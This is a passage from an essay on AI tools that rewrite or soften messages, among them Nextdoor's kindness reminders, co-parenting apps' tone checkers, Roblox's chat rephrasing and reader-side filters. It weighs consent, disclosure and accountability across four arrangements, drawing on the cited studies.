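Another reply is that many people choose a standard register, and it would be patronising to stop them. In *The reasonable person machine* (2026), Luise Freese, who writes about AI, grants that asking AI to make a message calmer or more professional sometimes protects people. In other cases, she argues, it becomes "automated self-policing", because what sounds reasonable often resembles the language that institutions already prefer. The choice is still the writer's, even under that pressure, and someone applying for a flat may have excellent reasons for it. But a writer who asks a tool to remove insults hasn't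 also asked for standard English, so the tool should offer the two changes separately.

The third reply is that a rewrite keeps more speech than deletion does. This is often true, and it is the best argument for rewriting posts that a platform would otherwise remove. But a rewrite can attribute to people words they never wrote, which deletion does not do. And because rewriting seems milder than deletion, a platform may be tempted to apply it to many posts that it would previously have left alone. For those posts, the rewrite should be compared with the original rather than with deletion.

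These replies justify much rewriting, but they don't justify removing harmless dialect without the writer's agreement. Whether the writer has agreed depends mainly on where the rewriting happens between writer and reader.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who consents | Who sees the original | Who should answer for the new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion the writer may decline | The writer | The writer, and sometimes the company | The writer, after a real chance to check them |
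| Automatic replacement before posting | At most, the writer agrees to the site's rules | The writer and the platform | The platform |
| Filter on the reader's side | The reader | The writer, and the reader on request | The filter's maker |
| Moderator's tool | The writer, only if the moderator asks | The writer and the moderator | The moderator and the platform |

Protasov and colleagues favour the first arrangement. They write that detoxification tools should suggest changes, not enforce them, and leave the final choice to the user. Yet the uses they list include online moderation and a streaming service that rewrites abusive words so that children can watch. In the streaming case, a parent rather than the speaker can decide whether to turn the rewriting on, so the service is a filter on the reader's side.

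### Suggestions in neighbourhood and co-parenting apps

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, announced AI-suggested rewrites in *Neighbors can use generative AI for a kinder and more engaging community* (2023). When a comment seems unkind, a "Kindness Reminder" appears with a gentler version. Nextdoor later reported that 36% of people who saw a reminder edited or withheld their comment, and that this contributed to a 15% fall in violations of its guidelines. These figures combine the AI version with an older reminder that had no suggested wording, so they don't measure what the rewrites added. The 36% figure also groups people who reworded a complaint with people who abandoned one, counting both as successes.

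Separated parents can get similar help from co-parenting apps, which carry their messages and keep records that a court can read. OurFamilyWizard's *ToneMeter & Writing Assistant* flags tense language and suggests a calmer version in one of five tones, including casual and direct. The user can edit or ignore the suggestion. The company promises that the tool "doesn't change your meaning" and that it will produce a neutral message however the writer felt, so it must be using "meaning" to exclude feeling. OurFamilyWizard says that in a six-month trial, the tool helped rewrite more than 10,000 messages for 2,500 parents, and 90% of users found the rewrites helpful. These figures don't show whether the messages kept their meaning or whether the other parent found them any better.

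These companies tell the writer more than the reader. OurFamilyWizard's page on the trial version, *ToneMeter AI*, says the other parent got a general notice that the writer might be using the tool but couldn't tell which messages it had changed. TalkingParents' page *Co-parenting support tools* says only the author sees the tone ratings. Under AppClose's *Co-Parent Assist*, only the message the user sends enters the official record, though the company may keep the draft, the suggestion and related scores. A judge could therefore read a long run of calm messages without learning that one parent's drafts were full of threats.

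Consent to an "optional" rewrite is also less free than it sounds. The University of East Anglia guide *Co-parenting Apps* notes that some local judges order parents to use such apps, most of which include a tone-checker. The order doesn't require parents to accept the app's wording, but a parent who expects a judge to read the messages has a strong reason to accept whatever sounds calmest.

#### An experiment with suggested wording

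The best evidence on optional rewriting comes from Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*. They set up online chats between pairs of Americans who disagreed about gun laws, with 1,574 participants in total. In some chats, GPT-3 regularly offered one partner three alternative wordings before a message went out. One was politer, one restated the other person's point, and one acknowledged their view as legitimate. The writer could send any of them, edit them or keep the original.

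Partners of people who received at least one set of suggestions rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats. They also scored about 2.5 points higher on willingness to respect political opponents. The people who received the suggestions also became more willing to respect opponents, but they didn't rate their conversations higher. Neither group's views on guns shifted more than in the ordinary chats. When the researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no lasting effect.

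Argyle and colleagues report that people accepted two thirds of the suggestions, 1,798 of 2,742. They also say that rephrasings replaced 899 messages, which is half of 1,798. If 1,798 counts each acceptance twice and 2,742 is correct, the acceptance rate was about one third. Either way, many people declined suggestions, so they had a real choice.

The experiment gives less evidence about meaning. Argyle and colleagues grouped the messages by topic and found the same mix of topics before and after rephrasing, but a message that went from opposing background checks to supporting them would have stayed in the same group. The suggestions also appeared whatever the tone of the message, so the experiment tested making ordinary political talk more considerate and included few of the hard choices that come with rewriting abuse.

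#### Whether a click is enough

A writer who accepts a suggestion is responsible for it only if they had a fair chance to notice what changed. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) cites earlier research in which people who used AI to write messages felt less accountable when communication failed, and blamed the AI. Involving writers more may help. In *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026), ten people used an AI tool to write replies to online hate, and they associated choosing among versions and editing them with a sense of agency and responsibility. Some felt that the generic or very empathetic suggestions did not sound like them. Writing also took longer with the tool, which a company that wants messaging to be effortless might see as a defect.

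Ten people are too few to settle the question, but the result supports showing writers several versions with the changes marked, rather than a single button that replaces the draft. The tool could also warn writers when the meaning seems to have changed, as DetoxLLM does, and offer a version that keeps their dialect.

Readers and writers disagree about when AI use should be disclosed. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave 727 people short descriptions of writing situations and asked whether the writer should disclose using AI. People imagining themselves as readers said yes more often than those imagining themselves as writers. When the writer had let the AI take the lead, readers thought disclosure more necessary, but writers thought it less so. A one-click rewrite is close to letting the AI take the lead. But the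 study covered texts such as cover letters, tutorials and stories, and people may expect less disclosure in a private argument.

Disclosure can also harm the writer. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reviews studies in which thanks and apologies seemed less warm when they were labeled as AI-assisted. The paper's own theory predicts no such penalty for cold messages, such as blaming someone. If that is right, a label would barely affect the tenant's complaint but could weaken an apology from the landlord.

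### Automatic replacement in Roblox chat

Roblox, a gaming platform with many young users, began rewriting chat messages automatically in March 2026. It had previously replaced forbidden text with hash signs. In *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026), the company gives the example of a player who swears while warning a friend about a monster. Under the old system, the friend would have seen only hash signs and missed the warning. Under the new one, "Hurry tf up!" might become "Hurry up!"

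Roblox's system initially rephrased only profanity, which is usually easy to rewrite faithfully. Roblox discloses more to readers than the co-parenting apps do. It notifies everyone in the chat when it rephrases a message, and also shows the sender what isn't allowed. But the announcement doesn't describe any step where the sender approves the new wording, and other players don't see the original. Roblox chooses the wording they read, but still counts the original as a violation by the sender.

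That matters little for "Hurry up!" It would matter more if a player swore while accusing someone of running a scam and the system published a milder accusation. A rewriter could also misread the monster example. The player writes that there's a monster "on your ahhh", apparently a respelling of "on your ass", which here just means "on you". The AAE sentence "I saw his ass yesterday" uses much the same construction. Roblox reports no test of how its rewriter handles dialect.

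The announcement also doesn't report any effect of the rewriting. The 5% fall in filtered messages and 6% fall in penalties from abuse reports that it mentions came from earlier experiments with warnings and time-outs. Techdirt's *Roblox Rolls Out AI-Powered Real-Time Rephrasing Of Profanity Within Chat* predicts that the feature will be controversial. Roblox has a good case for rewriting swearing in a children's game, where the alternative is a row of hash signs. The case would be much weaker on a site where adults argue about politics, unless senders could withdraw a rewritten message before it appeared.

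### Filters on the reader's side

A reader can also have messages rewritten on arrival. BestInterest, another co-parenting app, filters and softens hostile messages before its user sees them, and the other parent doesn't have to agree. Its founder, Sol Kennedy, explained how this works in *Dreading Their Next Message?*, an episode of the podcast Breaking Free from Narcissistic Abuse. If one parent writes that the other must drop off the children at nine or face court, the app passes on only the request to drop them off at nine. It shows that the message contains more, and the reader can open the original later, perhaps with a therapist.

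This arrangement is easier to defend than automatic replacement. The sender has no right to make someone read every insult, and the sender's own words remain on record. Some of the app's reviewers say that the person writing to them had abused them, and they use the app to remove the emotional force of the messages. The listing includes these testimonials but no measured effects.

Still, the filter in Kennedy's example removes the threat to go to court along with the hostility, so a reader who never opens the original could miss a legal warning about what the other parent may do next. The filter could keep the threat in calm words: "They want the children at nine and say they will go to court otherwise." The sender also has a stake in accuracy, because the reader will judge them and reply to them based on sentences they didn't write.

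### A moderator's tool

No large platform seems to let moderators publish a reworded version of someone's post. In the HateBuffer experiment, the system softened comments only on the moderators' screens, so it was closer to a reader's filter. On Nextdoor, volunteer moderators vote on whether to hide a reported post. The writer learns which guideline the post broke and can appeal by submitting the same text or an edited version.

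Publishing a moderator's rewrite would combine the problems of the other arrangements. The writer might not have agreed to it, readers might take it for the writer's own words, and the moderator might have a stake in the dispute. Nextdoor's moderators are neighbours, so the one rewording the tenant's complaint could be a friend of the landlord. It would be safer to send the writer the proposed wording with the notice that the post is hidden. The platform could still refuse to carry the original, but it would not publish a rewrite under the writer's name without the writer's approval.
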